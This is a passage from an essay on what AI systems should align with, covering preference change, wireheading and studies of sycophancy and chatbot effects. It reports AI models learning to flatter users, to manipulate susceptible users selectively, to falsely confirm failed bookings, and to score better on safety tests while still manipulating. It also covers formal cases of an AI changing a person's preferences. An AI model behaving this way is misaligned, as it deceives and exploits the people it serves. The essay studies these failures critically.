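Preferences, even corrected ones, are only one possible target. Gabriel distinguishes six things an AI could follow. A man might tell his AI every night to switch on his pleasure device, and say every morning that he wishes he used it less.

| What the AI follows | What it does about the device | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Switches it on whenever he says so | It takes his words literally, even if he chose them badly |
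| Expressed intentions | Switches it on in the way he means | He may intend something that harms him |
| Revealed preferences | Has it ready before he asks | It can't tell an addiction from a considered choice |
| Informed preferences | Does what he would want if he were rational and informed | A rational, informed person might still want to harm himself |
| Wellbeing | Does whatever is best for him | Hedonists and their critics disagree about what that is |
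| Values | Follows moral principles that he or his society accepts | Someone has to choose the principles |

Gabriel thinks the disagreement about wellbeing is fairly narrow, since most people accept that health, security, education, autonomy and relationships matter. It is narrow for most decisions an AI might make today, but theories of wellbeing disagree most about wireheading. His list of widely accepted goods also doesn't include variety.

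He also warns that people who have had few opportunities may learn to want less. A woman who has done the same dull job since she was fifteen may ask only for a shorter shift. An AI that gave her what she asked for would treat the effect of her circumstances as her considered view of a good life.

Gabriel prefers the last option, values, and would look for fair principles that people with different moral beliefs can all accept. He does not think AI developers have to discover the true moral theory first. A proposal to put everyone into bliss would then have to be acceptable to people who reject hedonism, and it is hard to see how it could succeed.

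Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object to preferences as a target for a different reason. A preference ranks one option above another but doesn't include the reason for the ranking. Someone who travels to see new places and someone who travels only for the enjoyment can have identical rankings for years, until a device can give them the enjoyment without the travel. An AI could predict that they would then choose differently only if it had learned their reasons.

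They add that people sometimes have no ranking for an AI to discover. A person may be unable to say whether a life of bliss is better than a varied one, worse, or exactly as good. An AI built to give every option a single score would still have to rank them, and might then steer the person towards the one it scored higher.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose instead aligning a general-purpose AI with the ideal of a good assistant. Such an assistant admits that it may not know what someone wants, helps them understand a hard choice, and leaves the choice to them. It lets their values develop without manipulating them, and may refuse requests that would harm others. This ideal suits the case of the man with the device, because the assistant can discuss his morning regrets with him before evening. It gives much less guidance about a single AI that decides everyone's future, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues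 would rather have many AI systems that follow publicly negotiated standards.

Some of the same researchers have since tried to describe values more precisely. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) proposes "thick models of value", which would separate what people care about from addictions, passing fads and social pressure. An AI with such a model should not mistake endless scrolling for a desire for connection. If a user asked for help with their health, it might learn that they wanted vitality and joy rather than the longest possible life.

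Edelman and colleagues argue that correcting people's preferences for the effects of ignorance or addiction depends on outside judgements, because someone has to say what counts as full information or as an addiction. Their own approach needs such judgements too. They would look for things that most people recognise as legitimate values, such as love and community, and a hedonist may ask why most people's opinion should decide whether pure pleasure is such a value.

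They also acknowledge that the work is still mostly theoretical, with few working examples. Despite the criticism, current methods for training language models on human preferences still treat those preferences as uniform and unchanging, as *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) notes.

### Wanting something new without knowing what

The wish for variety is harder for an AI to learn than most preferences. A man can tell it how warm he likes his house, but he can't tell it what will fascinate him in ten years, because people often don't know what will interest them until they come across it. Nobody in 1850 could have asked for jazz, and no record of what people listened to then would have shown that they wanted it.

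People can also be wrong about what would keep them interested. Many video game players have typed in a code that makes them invincible and then found the game was no longer worth playing. The philosopher Alan Watts imagined a person who could dream any life they liked each night. At first they would choose every pleasure. After a while they would want surprises, then risks beyond their control, and eventually they might choose to dream the life they already had. This is only a story, and some dreamers might happily stop at the pleasures. But if Watts was right about most people, an AI that granted only the wishes they could state would serve them badly.

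An AI could, however, learn that someone wants variety without predicting each new interest. It might notice that a woman seldom rereads a book, takes unfamiliar routes home, and is most grateful for recommendations outside her usual taste, and infer that she likes to be surprised. She could also ask it to surprise her. The wish is not especially hard to learn if the AI looks for patterns across her choices. If it looked at each choice separately, it might mistake her enthusiasm for pottery in March and Portuguese in June for two passing fads and miss her lasting desire for new interests.

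This reply solves only part of the problem, because the AI still has to choose surprises that interest her more than static would. It would have to try things and learn from her reactions, and it would again be hard to tell interest from compulsion. The AI could also know that she likes surprises without knowing how much pleasure she would give up for them.

A defender of bliss can use the same argument. If people can't judge a new kind of music until they have heard it, perhaps they can't judge bliss until they have felt it. By that reasoning, an AI that offers the woman unfamiliar books should also offer her an hour of bliss. An hour might be a fair test if she judged it afterwards, with the device off and any craving gone, because she could then compare it with everything else she had enjoyed. Permanent uniform bliss would prevent that comparison, because her experience would have to change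 for her to make it.

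## What if the AI can change what people want?

If a woman longs to see Patagonia, an AI can satisfy her by arranging the trip or by removing the longing. If the AI counts only satisfied preferences, it has a reason to do whichever is easier.

In 2007, a member of an online forum on utilitarianism asked whether it wouldn't be much easier to change people's preferences than to change the universe. In *The Preference Utilitarian's Time Inconsistency Problem* (2010), the computer engineer Wei Dai considered what a superintelligent AI might do if its goal were to satisfy the preferences of everyone who ever exists. It might persuade people to be content with the world as it is, or kill them all and create new people who are easier to satisfy.

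Dai then supposed that the AI counts only the people who exist when it makes a decision. This AI would no longer gain by replacing them, but its goal would change whenever someone is born or dies. To best achieve its current goal, it would rewrite itself to serve the people alive at that moment and ignore everyone born later. Dai doubted that a utilitarian would want the preferences of the people alive at one arbitrary moment to shape the whole future.

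One reader thought there were probably strong limits to how far an AI could persuade people, so persuasion would not be a disaster. Another replied that the AI would then alter people physically.

### Does a wirehead's approval prove anything?

Dai had also commented on "Welcome to Heaven", suggesting that a friendly AI might tell people they would prefer wireheading if they knew what it felt like. Kaj Sotala, another contributor to LessWrong, answered him in *You cannot be mistaken about (not) wanting to wirehead* (2010). Sotala at first took Dai to mean that people would approve of wireheading once they were wireheads. He corrected this when Dai objected, but his post is mostly about that cruder argument, which he had often heard and used himself.

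Sotala points out that wanting and liking are separate, so whether a wirehead wants to continue depends on how someone has altered his brain. The alteration could leave him wanting nothing else, or indifferent to whether the pleasure continues. He could even enjoy every minute and still want it to stop. If the alteration produces his approval, that approval is not evidence that he was wrong to refuse beforehand.

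Sotala then imagines "anti-wireheading", in which someone rewires a man to feel excruciating pain and want it to continue. If the pain stops, he compulsively tries to bring it back. He now wants the state he once refused, but hardly anyone would say this made the operation acceptable.

The anti-wireheading case is a good answer to people who defend wireheading by saying that wireheads would be glad of it. But hedonists don't need that defence, because they can recommend wireheading for the pleasure and condemn anti-wireheading for the pain, whatever either man wants. Preference theorists have more trouble with the case, since the man in agony is getting what he now wants.

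Sotala also claimed that people can be wrong about what they will like but never about what they want. Several readers found this too strong. One compared a man who refuses sushi but loves it once he tries it to a committed vegetarian who is forced to eat beef. The vegetarian likes the beef so much that he can't resist it afterwards, though eating it greatly distresses him. The first man was wrong about how sushi would taste, but the vegetarian was not mistaken, because he refused beef for reasons other than taste. A woman who refuses bliss could be like either man, depending on her reasons.

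Dai's example was a choice between two unfamiliar ice creams, one red and one blue. Someone picks the red one because they like the colour, but a friendly AI predicts they would pick the blue one if they knew how both tasted. Dai asked whether they wouldn't then switch. Sotala said he would, because he had wanted the better-tasting one all along and the AI had only told him which it was. But if he had wanted the best ice cream that wasn't blue, the prediction would make no difference. Similarly, someone may want the best life that doesn't depend on wireheading.

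Sotala also distinguished knowing about an experience from having it. People choosing a home tend to underestimate how much travel times will affect their happiness and overestimate how much extra space will. Someone who wants to be happy can use this fact without having lived in either home. Knowing what bliss feels like is different, and it's unclear how much of that knowledge an AI could add to a mind. Remembering a happy day doesn't make a person as happy as they were then. The memory may bring back a little of the happiness, or it may bring longing, bitterness or no feeling.

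Sotala therefore expected that a memory of bliss with no emotions attached would not change a person's preferences. He conceded that some people might choose wireheading if they learned exactly how much better it would feel. By the end, he and Dai largely agreed. Neither thought that a wirehead's approval proved anything, and both accepted that information could change some people's minds.

### Which changes should count?

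An AI that accepts some changes of mind and rejects others needs a way to tell them apart. Dai listed eight ways people's wants can change. He thought three were acceptable: working out a consequence of what one already believes, learning from new evidence, and correcting an old error in reasoning. He rejected changes that come from a new error or from brain damage. Changes from forgetting, deliberate alteration of the brain, or any other cause could be acceptable, depending on the case.

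Dai counted his own suggestion about wireheading as new evidence. He thought the AI should ask what a man would want if he knew how anti-wireheading felt, and the man would obviously refuse it. Asking what he would say after the operation would be more like asking what he would want after brain damage.

The list is harder to apply when one event changes a person in two ways. An hour of bliss, for example, might give a woman both new evidence and a craving. Sotala was not sure that even new evidence is always acceptable if the person doesn't want it. A recovering alcoholic may have good reason not to find out how a new whisky tastes.

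*Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) makes a similar distinction for AI systems that learn moral judgements from people whose answers change over time. Someone's later answers may express a better-formed view, which the AI should follow, but they may also come from considering less of the information, in which case it might be better to ignore them. The shift could look the same to the AI in both cases, so its designers have to understand what caused it.

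### Three rules for one offer

A simpler approach is to decide whose judgement counts, and three rules are available:

- **Present preferences:** the AI judges every possible future by what the person wants now.
- **Later preferences:** it judges each future by what the person would want while living in it.
- **Stepwise endorsement:** it makes one change at a time, and only if the person, as they are just before that change, wants it.

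*Utilitarianism and the replaceability of desires and attachments* describes a hypothetical pill that makes a happy person give up their career, their goals and the people they love, but raises their lifetime wellbeing. The post argues that taking the pill could be worse for the person if they would rather stay loyal to what they now care about, even if it also satisfied more of their desires overall.

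In *The Problem of Defective Desires*, Heathwood gives some support to the rule of later preferences. He defends a preference theory that counts people's actual desires, including those that someone else has artificially aroused. On this view, desires that an AI gives people count once they have them, but it doesn't follow that the AI should create those desires.

This invented example shows how the rules can disagree. A friendly AI offers a woman a treatment for low moods, then one that removes boredom, and finally uniform bliss. Each row gives her scores, from one point of view, for her current life and for her life after each of the three changes. The last row assumes she could briefly leave uniform bliss to give her scores while keeping her new preferences.

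| Who gives the scores | Life as it is | No low moods | No low moods or boredom | Uniform bliss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The woman as she is now | 50 | 70 | 40 | 10 |
| The woman without low moods | 45 | 75 | 80 | 30 |
| The woman without low moods or boredom | 30 | 70 | 90 | 60 |
| The woman in uniform bliss | 0 | 10 | 20 | 100 |

The three rules lead to three different lives. If the AI judges by her present preferences, it chooses the life without low moods, which scores 70. If it judges each life by the preferences she would have while living it, the scores are 50, 75, 90 and 100, so it chooses uniform bliss. Under stepwise endorsement, she accepts the first treatment (70 against 50) and the second (80 against 75) but refuses bliss (60 against 90), so she stays with the life she has after the second treatment.

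Another problem with the rule of later preferences is that it compares scores from different versions of her, who may not use the same scale. If we divided every score in the last row by 100, the woman in bliss would still rank everything in the same order, but her life would score 1 and come last. One reader of Sotala's post proposed judging a change by the person's preferences both before and after it and using the more pessimistic result. Another replied that this has the same problem with scales. The other two rules avoid the problem here because they compare scores only within a single row.

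### A chain of welcome improvements

Stepwise endorsement seems to respect the woman while letting her change, but another reader of Sotala's post argued that it would still lead her to wireheading. The reader saw no sharp line between small improvements to a mind and wireheading. On this view, most people would welcome the first few steps and want the next after each one, until they were one step short of being wireheads and could clearly see that they should take the last one. The reader concluded that an AI would be right to "fix" a person who refused at the start, as it would be right to fix a depressed patient.

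Changing one number in the table would produce this result. If the woman without boredom rated uniform bliss 95 instead of 60, she would accept the last step too. She would have agreed to every change and ended up in a life she originally rated 10 out of 100.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* discusses how choices that each seem to suit a person's concerns can together serve them badly, as in some addictions. A smoker who regrets forty years of cigarettes is a familiar case. The woman's case is harder to judge because the steps also changed her concerns, so that the series served her final concerns perfectly even though it served her original ones badly.

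Still, a series of improvements need not end in uniform bliss. If every step only made her happier, she could reach varied bliss and stop there. She would go on to uniform bliss only if some step made her care less about variety. In the table, removing her boredom raises her score for uniform bliss from 30 to 60, though she may have agreed to the change only because it would make dull days more pleasant.

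An honest AI would warn her of this before the treatment. If it also told her where the whole series was likely to end, she could refuse an early step because of a later one. But then her initial preferences would mostly decide the outcome, and stepwise endorsement would differ little from judging by present preferences.

The comparison with depression is also weaker than it looks. Treatment often gives depressed people back interests and hopes they had before they fell ill, but a healthy woman who refuses bliss has not lost anything that bliss would restore.

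The result also depends on how the AI divides the changes. The woman refuses the two treatments if the AI offers them together (40 against 50), but accepts them if it offers them one after the other. One reader who favoured making only changes that people currently want noticed that different orders could lead to many final selves. Another didn't mind, since the result had only to be "nice and tolerable". That is reasonable if chance decides the order, but an AI that preferred one final self could choose the order that led to it.

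A commenter on Dai's post expected people who could edit their own preferences to move away from wireheading, because he saw many more books on resisting temptation than on being satisfied with being fat or poor. This is decent evidence of which changes people would make first, but not of what they would want after several edits.

### A formal model of influence

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, put the problem in mathematical form. The standard model of an AI's decisions has a set of states the world can be in, a set of actions, the probability that each action leads to each state, and a fixed reward function that scores the results. They add the person's state of mind, *θ*, which includes anything that affects their judgements, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each state of mind has its own reward function,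 *R*_θ, and the AI's actions can change the state of mind as well as the world:

*T*(*s*′, *θ*′ | *s*, *θ*, *a*)

The model specifies the probability that the world moves from state *s* to *s*′ and the person from state of mind *θ* to *θ*′ when the AI takes action *a*. The same event can receive several scores, and the model doesn't determine which one the AI should use.

In one example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob initially rates seeing them at −100 and being left alone at 10. Seeing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who rates seeing more at 100 and being left alone at −100. If the AI stops showing them, his original preferences return.

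Suppose the AI adds up the scores Bob gives at the time. Over two rounds, influencing him yields −100 + 100 = 0, and leaving him alone yields 20. Over three rounds, influencing him yields 100 and leaving him alone yields 30. An AI that plans three or more rounds ahead will therefore convert him. The calculation would be the same if the AI gave him a pleasure device that he first dreaded and then loved.

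Bob might try to prevent this by giving the first exposure a much lower score. But the conspiracy theorist he would become could raise his own scores, and the two could keep adjusting their scores in response to each other forever.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight definitions of what it would mean for the AI to be aligned with Bob.

| Definition | How the AI judges what happens | Main weakness |
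|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | By Bob's state of mind at each moment | It has a reason to convert him |
| Final reward | By his state of mind at the end | It has a reason to convert him even in a single round |
| Initial reward | By his state of mind at the start | If he starts as a conspiracy theorist, it keeps him one |
| Natural shifts reward | By the states of mind he would have had without the AI | It can't aim to improve on these, and may still influence him badly |
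| Constrained real-time reward | By his state of mind at each moment, which the AI must let develop as it would have without the AI | It may be able to do almost nothing |
| Myopic reward | By his reaction to the next step alone | It may still influence him, and can't plan ahead |
| Privileged reward | By one state of mind chosen as the correct one | Someone has to choose it |
| ParetoUD | It acts only if no possible state of mind would rate the result below that of doing nothing | Doing nothing may be the only option |

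Coherent extrapolated volition is an example of privileged reward, because it judges by what idealised people would want.

An AI loyal to someone's original preferences can still have a reason to change them. In an example Carroll and colleagues adapt from Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. An AI that serves this ambition encourages him to write. Once he is a poet, he hates it and scores his life at −10 in every round, but the AI keeps encouraging him because his original self would have wanted that.

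Another of their examples has the same numbers as Bob's. Diana is tired and scrolling on her couch, and doesn't want her AI personal trainer to nudge her to exercise. Once she has exercised, she wants the nudges, even for times when she is tired. Many people would want the AI to nudge Diana and leave Bob alone, but any definition that uses only the numbers must treat the two cases the same way. A defender of bliss thinks that people who refuse it are like Diana, while a critic thinks they are like Bob, so this kind of calculation can't settle their dispute.

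Carroll and colleagues' own proposal, ParetoUD, is designed to avoid taking sides. It extends an idea from the philosopher Richard Pettigrew, who thinks a nudge is acceptable if the person considers it beneficial both before and after it happens. ParetoUD would allow the woman's treatment for low moods, because it scores higher than life as it is in all four rows of her table. It would rule out the other two changes because her present self rates them below life as it is.

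But the test covers every state of mind the AI could produce, and Sotala noted that the right technology could make anyone prefer anything. A powerful enough AI could make a version of the woman who treasures her low moods, and that version's preference would block the treatment even if the AI never created that version. ParetoUD would therefore let an AI do less for people as its power to change them grew.

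### After the 2024 model

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, criticise ParetoUD for being so cautious that it would often recommend doing nothing. They consider influence unavoidable, since people form many of their preferences through the tools they use and the people they spend time with. They would restrict how an AI may change a person over time rather than try to prevent all influence.

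They divide preferences into layers: immediate wants, practical goals, identity and values. One restriction limits the total conflict between these layers:

*J* = *D*₀ + *γD*₁ + *γ*²*D*₂ + … ≤ *ε*

Here *D*₀ is the conflict at the start, *D*₁ the conflict one step later, and so on. The weight *γ*, which is at most 1, can make later conflict count less, and *ε* is the most conflict the designers will tolerate. Another restriction is that the person, looking back at the end, would not strongly prefer that things had gone differently.

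These restrictions would help the man who uses his pleasure device every night and regrets it every morning, because his immediate wants conflict with his values. But an AI could also remove the conflict by changing his values so that he no longer minded. A contented wirehead could pass both tests, since his wants don't conflict and he approves of how his life has gone. Kanwal and Tran would need their proposed limits on manipulation and false beliefs to rule out this case. They would then have to say which influences count as manipulation, which is much the same problem as deciding which of Dai's eight kinds of change to accept.

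### The cost of freezing preferences

An AI could avoid this problem by recording what people want today and serving those preferences forever. It would then have no reason to care whether future wireheads approved of their lives. But an AI that had done this in 1700 might still be enforcing slavery, and people today are probably wrong about some things too.

The same thing could happen to one person. Carroll and colleagues imagine a therapy chatbot that learns what Charlie wants while he approves of his own unhealthy patterns of thought. The chatbot keeps encouraging those patterns, though Charlie would eventually have questioned them without it. Asking him again later might not help, because by then he might want whatever the chatbot had encouraged.

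Freezing people's current wants would also be a poor way to protect their wish for variety, because an AI that served only their present interests would leave them with the same favourites as they got older.

But an AI can judge by people's present preferences without freezing them, because people also have preferences about how they change. A woman may want to revise her values after reading, arguing with friends or living abroad, but not because an AI has adjusted her brain. An AI that followed this wish would let her come to care less about variety in any of the ways she accepts. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their model can express such preferences only indirectly, and suggest letting people score the changes themselves.

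This still gives people today some authority over the future, since they would decide which kinds of change are legitimate. They could leave that decision open to revision too, but only if somebody remained able to revise it, and nobody in permanent uniform bliss could. Anyone who objects to freezing human values therefore has a reason to object to imposing uniform bliss, even if they suspect that hedonism is true. A convinced hedonist would reply that changing our minds is useful only until we reach the best life, and that people in perfect bliss have already reached it.

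## Do today's AI systems push people towards easy pleasure?

Developers train many chatbots and recommendation systems partly on signs that users are pleased, such as a thumbs-up, a click or another hour of use. A system trained this way does better when people like what it gives them, whether or not it is good for them. These systems don't stimulate anyone's brain directly, but their training creates a weak version of the incentive that would lead a happiness maximiser to the bliss loop. Researchers can already measure some of the effects.

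### Flattery in ChatGPT

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model behind its chatbot ChatGPT. The update made the model noticeably more sycophantic, or inclined to tell users what they wanted to hear. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

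OpenAI trains its models with several rewards, including ones for being correct, helpful and safe. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, together weakened the main reward that had limited flattery.

Before the release, a small number of users tried the new version and seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and released the version because of the users' reaction. OpenAI later called this the wrong decision.

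If a chatbot tells a woman that her plan to quit her job is brilliant, she may give the answer a thumbs-up. Her rating measures how the conversation felt, and she gives it long before she knows whether the plan worked. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the problem, OpenAI promised to give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. That should discourage flattery that people come to regret, but it would not rule out wireheading, because a contented wirehead would be satisfied for life.

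### Learning whom to manipulate

Training a model on user approval can produce worse behaviour than flattery. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small language model on ratings from simulated users. In one setting, the model acted as a therapist for people tempted by a harmful habit, some of whom rewarded it for encouraging the habit. It gave sensible advice at first, but within a few rounds of training it began to encourage them. In another setting, the model learned to tell users that their booking had gone through when the booking tool had failed.

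Even when only 2% of the simulated users rewarded encouragement, the therapist model learned to recognise these susceptible users and encouraged only them. Suppose, for example, that honest advice gets a thumbs-up from 70% of all users, while encouragement gets one from 90% of the susceptible 2% and from 20% of everyone else. The model then gets the most thumbs-ups by encouraging the susceptible users and giving everyone else honest advice.

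| What the model does | Share of thumbs-up |
|---|---|
| Gives everyone honest advice | 70% |
| Encourages everyone | 0.02 × 90% + 0.98 × 20% = 21.4% |
| Encourages only the susceptible users | 0.02 × 90% + 0.98 × 70% = 70.4% |

Targeting does better by only 0.4 percentage points. A developer looking at average satisfaction would hardly notice the change, and nearly everyone who tested the model would find it well behaved.

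Williams and colleagues also tried to prevent the manipulation. Adding safety examples to the training did little to reduce it, but improved the model's scores on safety tests. Using another model to filter out bad conversations worked better in some settings, though it sometimes led to subtler manipulation.

The simulated users were easier to read than real people because their background descriptions hinted that they were gullible or relied too much on the chatbot. Williams and colleagues think the feedback these users gave is realistic for at least some minorities of real users. Their experiment is good evidence that training on approval can produce targeted manipulation, but it doesn't show how common this is in products people use.

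### Wanting a chatbot more and liking it less

Berridge's distinction between wanting and liking suggests a way to test whether a friendly chatbot can become a compulsion. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) made five versions of a language model by strengthening or weakening a pattern in its internal activity. The versions ranged from one that was cold and formal to one that was warm, joked and claimed to have emotions and experiences. In the main trial, 2,028 British adults each talked to one version for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks.

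After the first conversation, people rated the friendly versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones, on a scale from 0 to 100. By the twentieth, the difference was only 4 points, because people had come to find the friendly versions less engaging and the cold ones more so. Developers usually collect ratings from single conversations, where friendliness has its greatest advantage.

But people's attachment grew while their enjoyment faded. Each week, participants rated how sad they felt when their conversations ended. Those with a friendly version were about 6 points sadder on average, and their sadness rose faster over the month. They also expressed a stronger wish for AI companionship in future.

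This resembles the rat that returned to the electrified stick, though sadness at the end of a conversation is a mild sign of wanting. The sadness rose mainly in the last week, when participants were about to lose daily access, and people can be sad to lose something they never craved. Kirk and colleagues also found that 23% of participants came to want the AI more while liking it less. Some of them could be in that group by chance, since small changes in ratings can look like a trend. The difference between versions is a better guide, with one extra person in this group for every 23 who had a friendly version instead of a cold one.

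The friendly versions slightly improved people's mood right after a conversation, but this benefit also shrank. After a month, they had made no measurable difference to depression, anxiety, loneliness or general wellbeing. People assigned to discuss emotional subjects ended the month with slightly worse emotional health than people assigned to discuss politics.

Enjoyment and attachment both peaked when the model was moderately friendly, and people liked it less when it was friendlier than that. So a developer who wanted to please users as much as possible would have to stop well short of maximum friendliness, and even then users would get used to it.

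### Loneliness and other people

Chatbots might also affect people by taking the place of friends. OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) tested this in 2025 in a trial reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025). For 28 days, 981 people used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. The researchers randomly assigned them to text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice, and to personal, impersonal or freely chosen topics.

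People who spent more time with the chatbot ended up lonelier, saw less of other people and depended more on the chatbot, even after the researchers adjusted for where they started on these measures. But participants chose how long to talk, so people who were becoming lonely may have talked more. The differences between the randomly assigned groups were small. At equal levels of use, people with a voice version were slightly less lonely than people with text, and people assigned personal topics were slightly lonelier than people who chose their own topics.

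Loneliness fell a little in the trial as a whole, and so did time with other people. But every participant had a chatbot, so the season or the holidays could explain both changes.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* by paying 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants, some for two weeks and others for a single day. A browser extension blocked 36 services. Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations (a measure of how widely scores vary) more in the two-week group than in the one-day group, and the difference remained two weeks after the experiment ended. The two-week group also met more people face to face.

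Most of these users had relied on ChatGPT for work and practical questions, not for company. Without it, some asked a relative for a recipe or talked over ideas with a colleague. AI seems to have replaced other people for them because it was convenient, and they may have lost some company without looking for an easy pleasure.

Giving up AI made no measurable difference to people's mood or general wellbeing. The loneliness result is less certain than it looks, because 26% of the one-day group and 14% of the two-week group left before the final survey. Participants also knew how long they had gone without AI, and all of them had been willing to give it up for $40 a week.

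A flattering AI may make people less satisfied with their social lives even if they see their friends as often as before. In the longest experiment in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), 1,364 Americans either discussed personal problems with an AI over three weeks or had no AI conversations. People with a flattering AI rated their satisfaction with their social lives at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for people with a neutral one. They spent just as much time with other people, but they felt almost as well understood by the AI as by the people they knew, which seems to partly explain their lower satisfaction.

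Ibrahim and colleagues also let 500 people try a flattering, a neutral and a challenging AI without labels. Of these people, 54.6% said they would most like to keep talking to the flattering one. They were especially likely to say it understood them best, but no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice. An AI that followed revealed preferences would therefore flatter most of them. A critic would have to explain why a small loss of satisfaction with their friends should count for more than their choice.

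Other experiments found that chatbots help. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), a review of research on companion chatbots, describes an experiment in which talking to one relieved loneliness more than watching YouTube or writing a journal, and about as much as talking to a stranger. In another, college students who used a wellness companion for six weeks improved in emotional and general wellbeing compared with students who didn't use one. But in a third study, daily texting with a randomly chosen person reduced loneliness more than daily texting with a chatbot.

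These results are easier to reconcile if the effect depends on what the chatbot replaces. A man may be better off talking to it than watching videos alone, but worse off than if he had phoned his sister. Over a longer period, he could start by giving up the videos, get used to the chatbot, and then stop phoning her too.

*Living with AI Companions* (2026) followed users of the companion service Character.AI for about a year and found that sustained use predicted lower wellbeing, apparently because these users had less contact with people. Only 439 of the original 1,182 participants answered the second survey. Participants also chose whether to use the service, so something else may have led to both sustained use and lower wellbeing.

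### How far can slow influence go?

A system that people use every day might change them gradually, even if no single conversation has much effect. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested this with 3,160 people. For eight weeks, one group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. Their opinions moved by the equivalent of 1 percentage point. Another group used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation, which moved their opinions by 21 points.

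Open persuasion by AI can be very effective. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found that AI systems changed more minds than champion debaters and were nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising money for a charity. The AI's main advantage was that it could produce a lot of information quickly.

But people don't always act on advice they find convincing. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Cheung, 2026) reports an experiment in which participants discussed a donation with an AI, with another person, or not at all. They judged the AI more trustworthy and convincing than the human adviser, but all three groups made similar donations. This result may differ from Hackenburg and colleagues' because their AI was meant to raise money, while Cheung's was meant to advise.

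Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that the strong persuasive effects seen in experiments have not appeared in everyday life. One likely reason is that people can avoid an openly persuasive chatbot. Covert persuasion is harder to avoid, but it had little effect in Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla's experiment.

That experiment was about people's views on a policy, not their tastes. Someone who rarely discusses economic policy with a chatbot would have seen few of its arguments, but a person can watch hundreds of short videos in a week. People also come to like some things, such as twelve-tone music, through practice rather than argument. A system that filled every spare minute with easy entertainment might change someone's tastes without trying to persuade them of anything, and they might never get the practice they need to enjoy anything harder. The small effect on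 political opinion is little reason to expect this or to rule it out.

### One person's variety and everyone's

The chatbot trials measured loneliness, mood and attachment, but a person's interests could narrow while their friends and mood stayed the same. Whether AI reduces variety also depends on whose variety we count.

Suppose a thousand people ask the same AI for a story idea, and it gives them all something about a lighthouse keeper. Each person may write a story unlike any they have written before, but the thousand stories will resemble one another. A recommendation system could have the opposite effect. If it gave more sea shanties to a man who likes them and more opera to a man who likes opera, their tastes would move further apart, but each man would hear less variety.

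People mainly want variety in their own lives, so the music recommendations threaten that wish more directly. But people also get new interests from each other. If everyone's stories, recipes and opinions came from the same source, friends would surprise each other less. The people in Zhao and colleagues' trial who went back to asking relatives and coworkers may have heard a wider range of answers as well as having more company, though the trial did not measure this.

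### What developers aim for

OpenAI's published rules for its models, the Model Spec, explicitly discourage sycophancy, but they did not prevent the GPT-4o update, because none of the tests that could have stopped the release checked for sycophancy. OpenAI has since promised to add such tests and to block a release over behaviour problems, even when users' ratings look good.

Anthropic used an automatic classifier to measure sycophancy in its own model, Claude, when people asked for personal guidance. The classifier checked whether Claude was willing to disagree, kept to its position when challenged, and praised people's ideas only as much as the ideas deserved. By this measure, Claude was sycophantic in 9% of these conversations, according to the published results, which the programmer Simon Willison quotes on his blog. The rate was 25% for conversations about relationships and 38% for those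 about spirituality.

The average is fairly low, but in conversations about relationships, flattery can do the kind of damage that Ibrahim and colleagues found. Conversations about spirituality also matter, because an AI that agrees with whatever people already believe about the good life would be a poor guide to whether they should want bliss.

A sycophancy score would also leave out much of what makes a system good for people. A frank chatbot could still take up an evening that its user would rather have spent with friends. Zhao and colleagues suggest judging AI assistants partly by how they affect people's opportunities to meet and work together, which would come closer to measuring such effects.

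### From chatbots to a far more capable AI

The GPT-4o update and Williams and colleagues' experiment support one step in the argument about happiness maximisers, which is that a system rewarded for pleasing people can learn to do so in ways its developers did not intend. The systems in both cases dealt with users mainly through conversation. A more capable AI would have more ways to please people and, if it were still rewarded for their approval, the same incentive to use them.

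The small effects in the trials are only partly reassuring, because they depend on limits that a chatbot can't remove. People got used to the friendly versions, disliked too much friendliness, and could stop talking whenever they wanted. An AI that could alter the brain might remove all of these limits. OpenAI also withdrew its update within days partly because of user feedback, but people whom an AI had made perfectly content would have no reason to complain.

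Greater ability could also help. A system that understood people better might distinguish flattery from good advice more reliably than thumbs-up ratings allow, and its developers could train it to favor good advice. We can't predict from the trials which of these developments to expect, because each trial tested an existing system.

A month with a friendly chatbot gave people a small lift in mood that faded. This result does not count against uniform bliss, because a hedonist can also object that the lift was too small and did not last. The device hedonists have in mind would produce far more pleasure, and the pleasure would last.

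## What is the case for uniform bliss?

A LessWrong contributor argued in 2010 that an AI should put everyone into permanent bliss. In the contributor's view, people have good reason to distrust the idea in the present world, where anyone who gave up exploring and creating for pure pleasure would lose control of their surroundings and suffer for it. An AI that looked after everyone would remove this danger, so the contributor concluded that the distrust would no longer serve a purpose. The contributor also saw little difference between the AI's world and the Christian heaven.

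Set out in steps, the argument is:

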